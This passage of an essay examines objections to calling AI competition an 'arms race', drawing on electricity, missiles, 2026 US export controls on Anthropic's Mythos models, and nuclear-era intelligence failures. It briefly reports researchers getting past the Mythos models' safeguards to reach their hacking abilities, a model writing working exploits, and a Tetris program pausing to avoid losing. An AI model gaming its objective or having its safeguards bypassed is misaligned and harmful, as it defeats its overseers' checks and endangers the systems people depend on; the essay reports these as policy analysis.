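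#### Why some countries gained more than others

Ding and Dafoe expected countries with a broad electrical industry to have a lasting advantage, whereas Horowitz and others had suggested that a technology driven by commerce would spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies. Ding and Dafoe reasoned that buying a dynamo is easy, but electrifying an army takes thousands of people who can install, repair and improve electrical equipment, and most of them will come from civilian industry.

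Their test case was Russia. The Russian military promoted electricity energetically and in 1904 was among the first to jam enemy radio. But Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments. In 1914, one of the two main Russian armies at Tannenberg had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders from its radio messages, and they captured 100,000 Russians in the battle.

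Russia was poorer than Britain, so its failure might have had nothing to do with electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a new military technology of the same period with few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes equalled foreign ones. This makes the argument more convincing, though the comparison is imperfect, because submarines also needed electric motors and Russia had relied on Germany for engines. Ding and Dafoe accept that a single historical case can support only limited conclusions.

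If AI followed the same timetable, starting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe expected AI's total effect on logistics, communications, intelligence and manufacturing to matter more than any new weapon. They also thought a large supply of ordinary AI engineers would help an army more than access to a few star researchers.

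Ding and Dafoe's account also partly supports the defenders of race language. If the leader's advantage rests on its whole industrial base, a country that falls behind may stay behind for decades, which is much closer to Allison's fear than to a world in which everyone catches up. Horowitz still argued in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that AI's general-purpose character would limit first-mover advantages in most areas. But if Ding and Dafoe are right, the sensible response is to train engineers and reform armies, which takes many years, and a crash programme to build one device would miss most of the benefit.

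AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a company can copy software around the world in minutes, while a power grid needs copper, poles and generating stations. Lee made this argument in the book that Zwetsloot and colleagues reviewed. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that the wait for large gains from a new general-purpose technology has shortened over time.

### How a missile differs

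The critics' comparison is clearest when AI is set beside the main weapon of the later Cold War.

| | A nuclear missile | AI, as the critics described it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Carrying a warhead to a target | A wide range of tasks, most of them civilian |
| Owner | A state | Mostly private companies |
| Measuring a lead | Count missiles and warheads | No agreed measure |
| Spread to others | Slow, since few states can build one and they guard the designs | Often fast, through products, published research and copied software |
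| Effect on the economy | Small | Large |
| Time until it matters | Short, once the missile works | Decades, while organisations adapt |

The missile column is slightly oversimplified. The rockets of the space race were developed alongside ICBMs, and the same work led to satellites and GPS. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the number of missiles or battleships showed which state was ahead but not whether it could use them effectively.

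Not all of these differences are reassuring. A rival's software is harder for a government to assess than an aircraft carrier under construction, and Horowitz expected governments to assume the worst as a result. An AI treaty would also have no obvious number to cap, whereas the superpowers could cap launchers.

### Whether a general-purpose technology can feed an arms race

This objection doesn't rule out an arms race. Horowitz did as much as anyone to establish that AI is an enabler, but four months after his paper appeared, he wrote in CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) that an AI arms race was coming. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, he expected "many AI arms races" involving many countries and some armed groups, rather than a single contest between the United States and China.

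The history of electricity illustrates the difference between a general-purpose technology and a weapon. HMS *Dreadnought* and later battleships were at the centre of the arms race between Britain and Germany before 1914, and Ding and Dafoe describe electricity as being at the core of these ships. Electrical communications and range-finding equipment let their heavy guns fire together at long range, and wireless telegraphy let the fleet act as a unit. Electricity improved the weapons in this arms race, but nobody would call it an "electricity arms race".

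AI could take over the pilot's role in armed drones. The US military's MQ-9 Reaper has a human pilot who flies it remotely and decides when to fire. Horowitz notes that a version piloted by a computer would look the same from the outside, since only the software would differ. If two countries built such drones as fast as they could in response to each other, most people would call it an arms race, even though image recognition also has civilian uses such as sorting photographs.

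The objection therefore counts against calling all AI competition an "arms race", as Yang and many headlines did. It leaves open whether armed forces are racing in particular weapons. Scharre agrees in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that AI is not a weapon, but he relies on military spending figures to judge whether such a race exists.

### When the general-purpose system is also a weapon

In 2018, Maven's software could mark a vehicle in a video, but an air force still needed a drone, an analyst, a commander and a missile to harm anyone, so it was easy to say that an AI system was not a weapon. By 2026, it took much less to turn a general-purpose system into a harmful one.

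In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, describes it as a general-purpose model similar to one the company already sold. It was also very good at finding *zero-day vulnerabilities*, software flaws that the developers don't know about. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of them within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working exploits, the programs that use such flaws to break into a computer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, the work of turning a flaw into an exploit had always slowed attackers down, and the model substantially reduced it.

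An exploit is much closer to a weapon than a label on a video is. States use exploits to spy on each other and damage each other's equipment. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The model was also a tool for defence. Anthropic offered it first to companies and agencies that would use it to repair their own systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. An exploit stops working on every computer that installs a fix for the underlying flaw, so a stock of exploits loses its value in a way that a stock of missiles does not. But repairs take time, and when Anthropic published its technical findings, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unfixed.

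A government therefore has a strong reason to get such a model before its rivals do, even if it only wants to protect itself. This looks more like an arms race than did the competition Pascal and Hwang had in mind. The model also went beyond the incremental gains they foresaw, although finding flaws in browsers is not the same as changing the balance between two armies.

Mythos fits better with Ding and Dafoe's timetable. They said that AI's largest effects would come after decades of adoption, not that it would have no military use before the 2050s. Radio reached the British fleet twelve years after Hertz's demonstration, and Mythos came about fourteen years after the advances in deep learning. Mythos fits less well with their emphasis on many small improvements over any single powerful capability.

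Critics in 2018 called AI a general-purpose technology to argue that it was not a weapon. Mythos could be both, because the skill that lets a model write and repair ordinary software also lets it find flaws in software that other people depend on.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

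According to the law firm's account, the order stemmed from reports that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and could access their full hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them.

The department used the law on *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, the category in which the critics would put AI. But one of the two grounds the department gave was a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other was its power over emerging technologies essential to national security.

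Officials had to interpret export law broadly to cover an AI model. According to Mayer Brown, the US Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested otherwise. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Export law applies more easily to a missile, which has to leave the country before a foreigner can use it.

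On 26 June the department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again after assessing what its letter called "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June.

The episode is imperfect evidence of how the government sees AI. Earlier in the year, the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the two were fighting in court, so some observers suspected officials were singling the company out. But OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that June at the government's request, which suggests the concern went beyond one company.

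Later events supported Sherman's 2019 warning. To keep a dangerous ability from foreign spies, the government temporarily took a general-purpose product away from everyone, including allies who wanted it for defence. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House.

But the order also showed that AI was easier to control in one respect than the comparison with electricity implies. One letter to one company took two of the world's most capable models out of use within about a day. This was possible because the strongest models ran on computers that their makers controlled, so the makers could turn them off. A government in 1900 could not have kept electric motors from foreigners this way. Turning off a model would not stop another country from building its own, however. Chatham House argues that such restrictions cannot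 fully prevent the technology from spreading, and that blocking a release does not slow the research behind it.

### Whether limits still make sense

Kania thought that AI's character made traditional arms control "unlikely to be effective". Researchers shared ideas across borders, private companies did most of the work, and armed groups could already buy useful technology. The Islamic State, for example, was using cheap commercial drones. By April 2018, 26 countries had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but Kania doubted that a major military would give up such an important and fast-changing technology. She also did not see how countries could verify that others had complied.

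The June 2026 order weakens part of this argument. Kania was writing about an open field in which researchers published most of their findings. A few companies later built models that they kept on their own servers, so a government that wants to limit those models can deal with the companies directly. Her doubts about trust and verification are harder to answer, because the United States was restraining an American company, and China has no comparable way to check what American agencies do with the same model.

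Dropping the arms race metaphor could, however, make people less likely to look for ways to limit AI. People who think of an arms race tend to think of treaties too, as the signatories of the 2015 open letter did, but those who think of AI as the new electricity may not, since no one ever proposed a treaty to limit electricity. Geist came close to this view in 2016, when he argued for recognising the race and preparing to control it.

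The critics themselves mostly continued to draw on Cold War precedents. Pascal and Hwang wanted official talks modelled on those of the Cold War. *The Folly of an A.I. Arms Race Framework for U.S.-China Relations* (2021) rejects the frame in its title but recommends Cold War practices such as channels of communication and shared norms for the safe use of new technology. Kania pointed to *permissive action links*, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States developed them for its own weapons and later shared the technology openly to make everyone safer. She suggested that major militaries could similarly agree on standards for testing AI and on "circuit breakers" that would keep people in control of it.

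These measures would make AI safer to use but would not limit how much of it anyone could have. Some later writers have sought stronger measures. The papers that Perry World House and RAND published in 2025 agree with Kania that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, but one of their proposals is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Edelman's doubt about export rules also applies here, since Mythos would count as both military and civilian.

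People have tried before to limit a technology that civilians also wanted. Between the world wars, Winston Churchill and others proposed putting air power under international control, according to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, which calls this one of the few broad campaigns to restrict a technology because it was dangerous in itself. Governments never agreed to the proposal, and they bombed each other's cities a few years later.

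Limits on AI in general look no more likely. Limits on something narrower might be possible, such as a type of armed drone or a model's ability to break into computers. Inspectors could at least begin to verify a drone treaty by counting drones, but to verify a treaty on what models can do, they would need to test the models. Governments would then have to let a rival's inspectors near the systems that their own intelligence agencies use.

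## The objection that race talk brings about the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that race talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, and that it could also start a race. They each directed a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and wrote the paper in November 2017, less than three months after Putin's remark.

Sociologists would call such a belief a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. Robert Merton, who introduced the term in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank. If enough customers believe a false rumour that the bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Each customer acts sensibly, because anyone who waits while the others queue may lose their savings. Governments that hear talk of an AI race may be in a similar position.

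### The 2018 paper

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about a broader contest than the 2015 open letter covered, in which companies and states rushed to develop powerful general-purpose AI, whether or not they put it in weapons. They accepted that the rhetoric had some basis, since industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced its ambition to lead.

They separated the harm that race talk could do by itself from the harm of an actual race, and they saw two risks in the talk alone. The first was that it would hinder the long, patient discussion among many groups needed to work out how AI could benefit most people, because people who expect disaster if a rival wins are unlikely to have that patience. In the Cold War, talk of technological superiority had fed a politics of fear in the United States. The second risk was that winner-takes-all language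 would help start a race that had not begun.

An actual race would be worse. Developers in a hurry would have less time and less reason to take precautions or to consult the people their systems would affect. A government that thought its rival was about to gain an unbeatable lead might attack first. If one group did win, it would hold enormous power, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that most of the possible winners would use it responsibly.

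Later writers have not always made this distinction. Thilo Hagendorff, who cited the paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), wrote that the race makes safety measures and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". He also thought that an actual AI race had long been under way. If so, race talk can make the race worse but cannot start it, and changing the language would achieve less.

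#### Advice to researchers

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered advising AI researchers to avoid the phrase, on the grounds that the idea of an AI race is an *information hazard*, Nick Bostrom's term for true or plausible information that can do harm by spreading. They decided that silence made sense only while few people had heard the idea. Once heads of state were repeating it, researchers could do more good by pointing out its dangers and studying how to reduce them.

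Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the researchers who had signed the 2015 open letter to also oppose a general rush to build powerful AI. They thought the timing was good because few governments had settled on an AI strategy and several were asking experts for advice. In 2017, researchers at Asilomar, California, had agreed on a set of principles, including that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh urged researchers to press that principle on companies and governments.

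#### Other ways to describe the competition

Politicians use race language partly because it motivates people, so the paper suggested alternatives that might also motivate them. One was to present AI as a shared project for solving problems every country has. Another was to stress cooperation on safety as countries put AI into settings where failures could kill people. A third was to present responsible development as a way to earn the public's trust.

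None of these involves an opponent, which may be why they have had less appeal in politics. A rival creates a deadline and a reason to spend money now. Some later critics have compromised. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, proposed calling the competition a "geopolitical innovation race". This term drops the reference to weapons but keeps the race, so an official who fears losing still has much the same reason to hurry.

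### How the prophecy would fulfil itself

According to this objection, race talk starts a loop. A leader declares a race, and a rival takes this as a statement of intent. Both governments then fund faster development, and caution starts to look like losing. The first leader points to the rival's response as proof that the race was real all along. Each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

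Declaring a race affects a rival only if the rival's decision-makers hear the declaration and it changes what they believe. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was hard to miss, since it opened with the statement that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It is less clear how much the plan changed anyone's mind. China's 2017 plan had already treated AI as a field of international competition, and if China's government already believed it was in a race, it would have learned little from the American declaration.

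For race talk to bring about a race, the rival also has to take it as a guide to policy, though much of it is meant for audiences at home. Roper wanted to hurry the Pentagon, and Yang wanted votes. Transformer recounts that in 2018, when Facebook faced calls for regulation, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A well-informed foreign official might discount all of this, but officials have a reason to take hostile words seriously, because a government may suffer more from dismissing a real threat than from preparing for one that never comes. Meserole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018) described how such fears could arise between powers each trying to exploit AI for themselves.

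If race talk leads a country to spend more on AI, a race follows only if its rival can respond in kind and does. The rival might instead improve its defences, steal the technology, ask for talks or compete in another area. According to Transformer, Chinese developers had fewer advanced chips than American ones and put more of their effort into efficiency and adoption. According to a critique of the race metaphor in Lawfare, knowledge about AI leaks because developers quickly copy each other's methods. A country that spends more to get ahead can therefore speed up its rival too.

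For race talk to make caution look like losing, officials have to believe that precautions slow development and that the rival is not taking them. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes Cruz, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a bargain in which the public accepts some danger to privacy and security now in exchange for a lead the country can use later to set the rules.

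Samm Sacks, an American senior fellow at New America who has studied China's technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the 2025 Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is direct evidence that American race language can weaken advocates of caution in China, an effect that most accounts of the loop simply assume.

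The objection depends on the leader who first declared a race taking the rival's response as proof of one, and overlooking the possibility that the rival was reacting to the declaration. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the model showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek built R1 because of anything American officials said, but the episode shows how readily officials can use a rival's success to argue for removing restrictions.

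This last step also makes the theory hard to test, because a China that races in response to American talk ends up looking the same as a China that had always meant to race. The best evidence would be about timing, such as an otherwise unexplained increase in Chinese spending soon after an American declaration.

Even the starting point is uncertain. If Kerry was right about the origin of China's 2017 plan, the sequence began when a computer program won at Go, before American leaders had said much about a race with China.

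Race talk can do damage even if it does not start a race between countries. If American legislators drop a safety rule because they fear China, Americans are less safe whether or not the Chinese government noticed the talk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about public discussion also concerns harm within a country, and it requires far fewer assumptions than the claim that talk will start a race.

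### Scharre's argument about unsafe systems

Paul Scharre made a more military version of the argument in his Foreign Affairs essay *Killer Apps*, where he wrote that rushing to use unsafe AI was a greater danger than falling behind.

The reasoning starts from the learning systems of the time, which worked well on situations like those in their training data but could fail badly on others. Some scored well without doing the task, as when a Tetris program paused the game just before losing. Opponents could also fool them. Researchers had made an AI system read a stop sign as a speed limit by putting a few black and white squares on it. A similar trick might make a hospital look like a military airfield in a satellite image.

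Testing for such faults often takes longer than testing ordinary military equipment. Scharre imagined a government that had developed an AI system for breaking into enemy networks undetected. The first country to use such a system would gain a great deal. If the government suspected that a rival was close to having one, it might cut the tests short, even if the suspicion was wrong.

Scharre criticised Griffin's 2018 remark about an AI arms race for showing no awareness of these risks. He called for more money for safety research and for teams that would attack AI systems before an enemy could. He also recommended talks with China and Russia about which uses were too dangerous, and wanted officials to talk less about an arms race and more about reliability.

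Scharre's examples are better evidence that competition leads to carelessness than that race talk does. Makers of self-driving cars cut corners, but they were in a real competition with each other. In 2018 government auditors found that American weapons were full of security flaws that simple tools could exploit. Scharre did not trace those flaws to race rhetoric, so military buyers can apparently neglect testing without it.

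Whether rushing is more dangerous than falling behind is also difficult to settle. Scharre accepted that the leading country would gain economic and military advantages, and that the United States might lose its military edge because of China's control over Chinese companies. He did not estimate how large that loss or the losses from accidents would be. His essay did show that a country can be harmed by its own haste, which counts of users, patents and supercomputers do not measure.

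In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre rejected the idea that an arms race was under way but still warned about rushed testing. On this account, believing in a race is enough to make governments careless, even if no race exists.

Eric Schmidt, who had helped make the case for competing hard, later described the same danger. He, Hendrycks and Wang recalled the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology rather than fall behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the passage in their own argument against racing, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The two sides therefore agree about much of the mechanism but disagree about whether a government can avoid it by declining to talk or act like a competitor.

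### Objections and replies

#### Governments respond to capabilities

Many scholars of international relations think that governments pay more attention to what rivals can do than to what they say. When the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, it gave China a strong reason to make its own, and on this view softer language would have changed little.

The critics can answer that a rival's AI is hard to count or inspect, and Rendall and colleagues add that tests of what AI can do are often imprecise. Officials who cannot measure a rival's progress will rely more on public statements. Declaring a race can also lead to action, because the people who declare it often go on to write the budgets.

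But a government's actions may not match its rhetoric. The Trump administration declared a race for dominance and also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Chinese officials would have seen less evidence of a race in the shipments than in the speeches.

This objection probably limits the argument without defeating it. Language should matter most where the evidence about capabilities is poor, and least where a government has just done something costly and obvious. The related claim that *racing* provokes racing is easier to defend. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that one country's attempt to reach AGI first makes its opponents more likely to try too. That could be true even if speeches hardly matter.

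#### Silence may leave a country unprepared

Allison and Roper feared that Americans would do too little without some alarm. Samm Sacks, a critic of the race framing, has described how well it works in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Most of the critics reply that they never asked for silence. Pascal and Hwang wanted American leadership in AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh knew that the race metaphor motivates people, so they looked for other ways to motivate them. A government can fund research, train engineers and test its weapons without announcing that one country will win.

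A calmer description of AI competition could justify research funding, but it may not secure it. If legislators vote for research money only when they are frightened of China, the calmer description may be more accurate and still lead to less research. Critics of the race metaphor have not shown that their alternatives would raise comparable sums. Its defenders have to show that alarm leads to useful preparation, since it can also lead to hastily built weapons and weaker safety rules.

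#### Critics spread the idea too

Anyone who warns against an AI arms race has to use the phrase, and a hurried reader might remember only that such a race exists. The 2015 letter made the phrase better known, and Scharre's essay used it in its subtitle, "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race".

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that the harm depends on how many people have already heard the idea. This is a good answer for 2018, when the phrase was already in newspaper headlines, but a weaker one for the researchers who were warning in 2015 about a race that had not yet begun. The way critics give the warning also carries a risk. Telling officials that other countries will rush unsafe systems into use gives them another reason to fear those countries, unless the warning comes with a practical way to cooperate.

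### The argument after 2022

By 2025 the most prominent talk was about AGI and lasting dominance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism had sharpened. In a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remained one. The paper's central argument, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story came almost entirely from the West and did not match how people in China described their own aims. The race to AGI that did exist was mainly between American companies.

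The 2018 paper, by contrast, treated the rhetoric as partly a reflection of real changes in strategy. The later paper also pays much more attention to who benefits. Many of the story's promoters stood to gain through investments, looser regulation or political influence.

Transformer's article, which draws on later work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, gives an early example. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. OpenAI's financial motive does not show that the claim was false, but it gives officials a reason to ask for evidence before acting on what a company tells them about a rival.

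If American companies are mostly racing each other, though, fear of China may be more an excuse for the hurry than its cause. Removing that excuse would make the companies easier to regulate, but they would still face pressure from investors and competitors.

A wider group took up the argument in the Bennett School of Public Policy's anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, published in Cambridge on 29 June 2026. Its contributors include a historian of war, a former Japanese foreign minister and two French envoys for the Paris AI summit. They agree that the framing is powerful because it can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

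Verity Harding, who led the project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, also wrote that in a race with no known end, the only rule is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. A government that believes it is in such a race has no obvious point at which it could be careful again without fear of falling behind.

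The historian Lawrence Freedman described how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as firmly as real threats from abroad. This helps explain how race talk can bring about a race, because a leader who has promised voters victory will find it politically difficult to announce that there is no race. The economist Diane Coyle considered countries outside the two main powers. For them, the metaphor turns decisions about their own economies into a choice between Washington and Beijing.

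Although the book was written against the arms race metaphor, its contributors hold different views. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, the French envoys, reject the race framing altogether, while Harding thinks that competition between nations is inevitable but objects to treating it as an arms race. Kono Taro, the former foreign minister, uses Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence when they become complacent about new technology, a concern close to the fear of being unprepared held by the metaphor's defenders.

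Harding proposed the Space Race as a better comparison, because diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into a set of rules. But the Space Race may instead show that race talk does not stop rivals from cooperating on rules. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, after a decade in which American leaders had spoken constantly of a race, and while both countries were still trying to put a person on the moon.

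In a June 2026 interview with WIRED, Harding also interpreted the Trump administration's attempt to put export controls on American models as a symptom of the arms race framing. Fear of foreign rivals played a part in that month's order against Anthropic, but a government uninterested in winning a race might also have worried about the reported weakness in the models' safeguards.

The claim that the race is a fiction is hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. People had been announcing a race since 2017. If China was still not trying to win a race to superintelligence eight years later, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argued, then the talk had not produced the predicted response. The effect may be weak or slow, a shortage of chips may have held China back, or the strongest talk about AGI may have been too recent to have had an effect. Rendall and colleagues take the more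 cautious view that China does not yet appear bent on such a race but could feel compelled to join one if the American story becomes widely accepted.

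## The objection from nuclear history: the German bomb, the bomber gap and the missile gap

Haydn Belfield's objection, drawn from nuclear history, is that a country can also start racing because it has misjudged its rival, whatever either side has announced. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* appeared in May 2022 on an internet forum popular with people who worry about extreme risks from AI, the readers Belfield most wanted to warn against repeating the mistake.

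The essay is about Leo Szilárd and Daniel Ellsberg. Szilárd was the Hungarian physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Both men spent much of their lives opposing nuclear weapons, but they had earlier helped the American build-up because they believed that a totalitarian enemy was ahead. Belfield calls such a crash national programme a *sprint*, and argues that in both cases the enemy was not sprinting.

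In July, Belfield and the researcher Christian Ruhl published a more cautious version for officials, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They used the political scientist Charles Glaser's term *suboptimal arming* for a build-up "poorly matched" to the state's security environment. They accepted that some sprints respond to real threats, and that even a mistaken sprint need not be suboptimal or dangerous, because a government can be wrong about its rival and still have acted sensibly on what it knew.

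### The German bomb

Szilárd thought of the chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. Secrecy became much less useful in December 1938, when the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with slow neutrons and produced the first evidence that its atoms could split. The New York Review of Books lists this discovery among the good reasons Allied scientists had to think Germany was ahead. Another was evidence of German interest in heavy water, which can slow the neutrons in a reactor. Physicists who had fled Hitler also knew how many able colleagues, including Werner Heisenberg, had stayed behind.

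On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilárd had helped write. It asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, money for experiments, and attention to the supply of uranium. Belfield describes it as a call for a Manhattan Project, which overstates what it asked for. Roosevelt did not approve a full atomic programme until October 1941.

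Hitler decided against a sprint of his own in June 1942, according to Belfield and Ruhl. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Other arms factories also needed the raw materials and workers. In the May essay, Belfield also cited Heisenberg's inability to guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, a reason the July article leaves out.

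Historians disagree about why the German physicists got no further. London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg* argues that they wanted to build a reactor, not a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) went further and said they had quietly agreed to play down the bomb so that Hitler would not demand one. This fits poorly with the evidence from Farm Hall, the English house where British agents secretly recorded ten captured physicists in 1945. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how the Germans were shaken to realise they were far behind and wondered how to explain it. Physicists who had held back on purpose would probably have been less surprised. Belfield's argument does not depend on the answer, because on each of these accounts Germany had no serious bomb programme.

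British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but they made little effort to alert the Manhattan Project, and the Americans did not accept what they were told. In November 1944, American investigators travelling behind the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. Fear of a German bomb had by then been fading for more than a year, according to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), and many of the project's scientists had begun to worry about the world after the war instead.

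Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. According to the Nuclear Museum, conversations with Niels Bohr persuaded him that the bomb would probably lead to an arms race. He still kept working because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, as he explains in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). He resigned when he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb long before.

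Rotblat's departure could easily have discouraged others from leaving. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) reports that security officers compiled a thick file accusing him of spying, and that his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. The authorities also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. But a reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that the news about Germany was not much of a secret at Los Alamos. The scientists had joined because of Germany, but in his own account, published in 1985, Rotblat wrote that most of those he asked had stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

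The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product in 1944, its peak year. Belfield and Ruhl suggest that better intelligence in 1942 could have freed this money for other war production. But they also think the scientists were "surely right" to begin, given how little they knew. Its start is therefore a poor example of suboptimal arming. The last months of 1944 are a better example, because the scientists then had the information they had lacked in 1942 and almost none of them acted on it.

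### The bomber gap

Ten years later American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet aircraft, an episode Belfield treats only briefly. In 1954 the Soviet Union had shown a new long-range jet bomber, which Americans called the Bison. At an air display outside Moscow on 13 July 1955, American military attachés saw ten Bisons fly past, then nine more, then another nine. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many Bisons as the 28 it had shown. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *The Wizards of Armageddon*, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

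The attachés had probably seen the same planes more than once. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later official CIA history, concluded that ten aircraft had apparently circled the reviewing stand in different formations. Kaplan mentions this as an unconfirmed theory.

Air Force analysts also worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts and that the Soviet Union would open a second factory. They then applied a "learning curve" from American aircraft companies, which had built planes faster as they gained experience. In 1956 a *National Intelligence Estimate*, the intelligence agencies' joint written judgement, forecast a Soviet force of up to 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. American planners thought an all-out attack on the United States would require about that many, so analysts who assumed that Soviet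 leaders wanted to be able to make such an attack found the forecast easy to believe.

A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor estimated Soviet military spending and knew how to interpret the serial numbers on factory goods. In photographs, the tail numbers of Bison bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24, or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. If so, the Soviet Union was building only about half as many bombers as officially estimated. The Air Force replied that the economists had seen too few planes to be sure.

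The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, according to the CIA. Even counting the Bear, a more successful model, it had only about 150 heavy bombers and tankers in 1961. Belfield reports that the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500 bombers between 1954 and 1957 "in response" to the estimates. The scare can explain only part of this expansion, because the American B-47 jet bomber had entered service in 1953, two years before the Moscow display.

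### The missile gap

American forecasts of Soviet bombers fell in late 1957, mainly because fear of missiles had replaced fear of bombers. On 26 August the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States and against which there was no defence. On 4 October it launched Sputnik. According to *American Heritage*, *Newsweek* threw away 1.3 million copies of a cover about Detroit's new cars so that it could put the satellite on the front. In November a committee that President Eisenhower had asked to study early warning and the protection of civilians delivered the Gaither Report, a secret and alarming review of American defences. Newspapers were soon discussing it.

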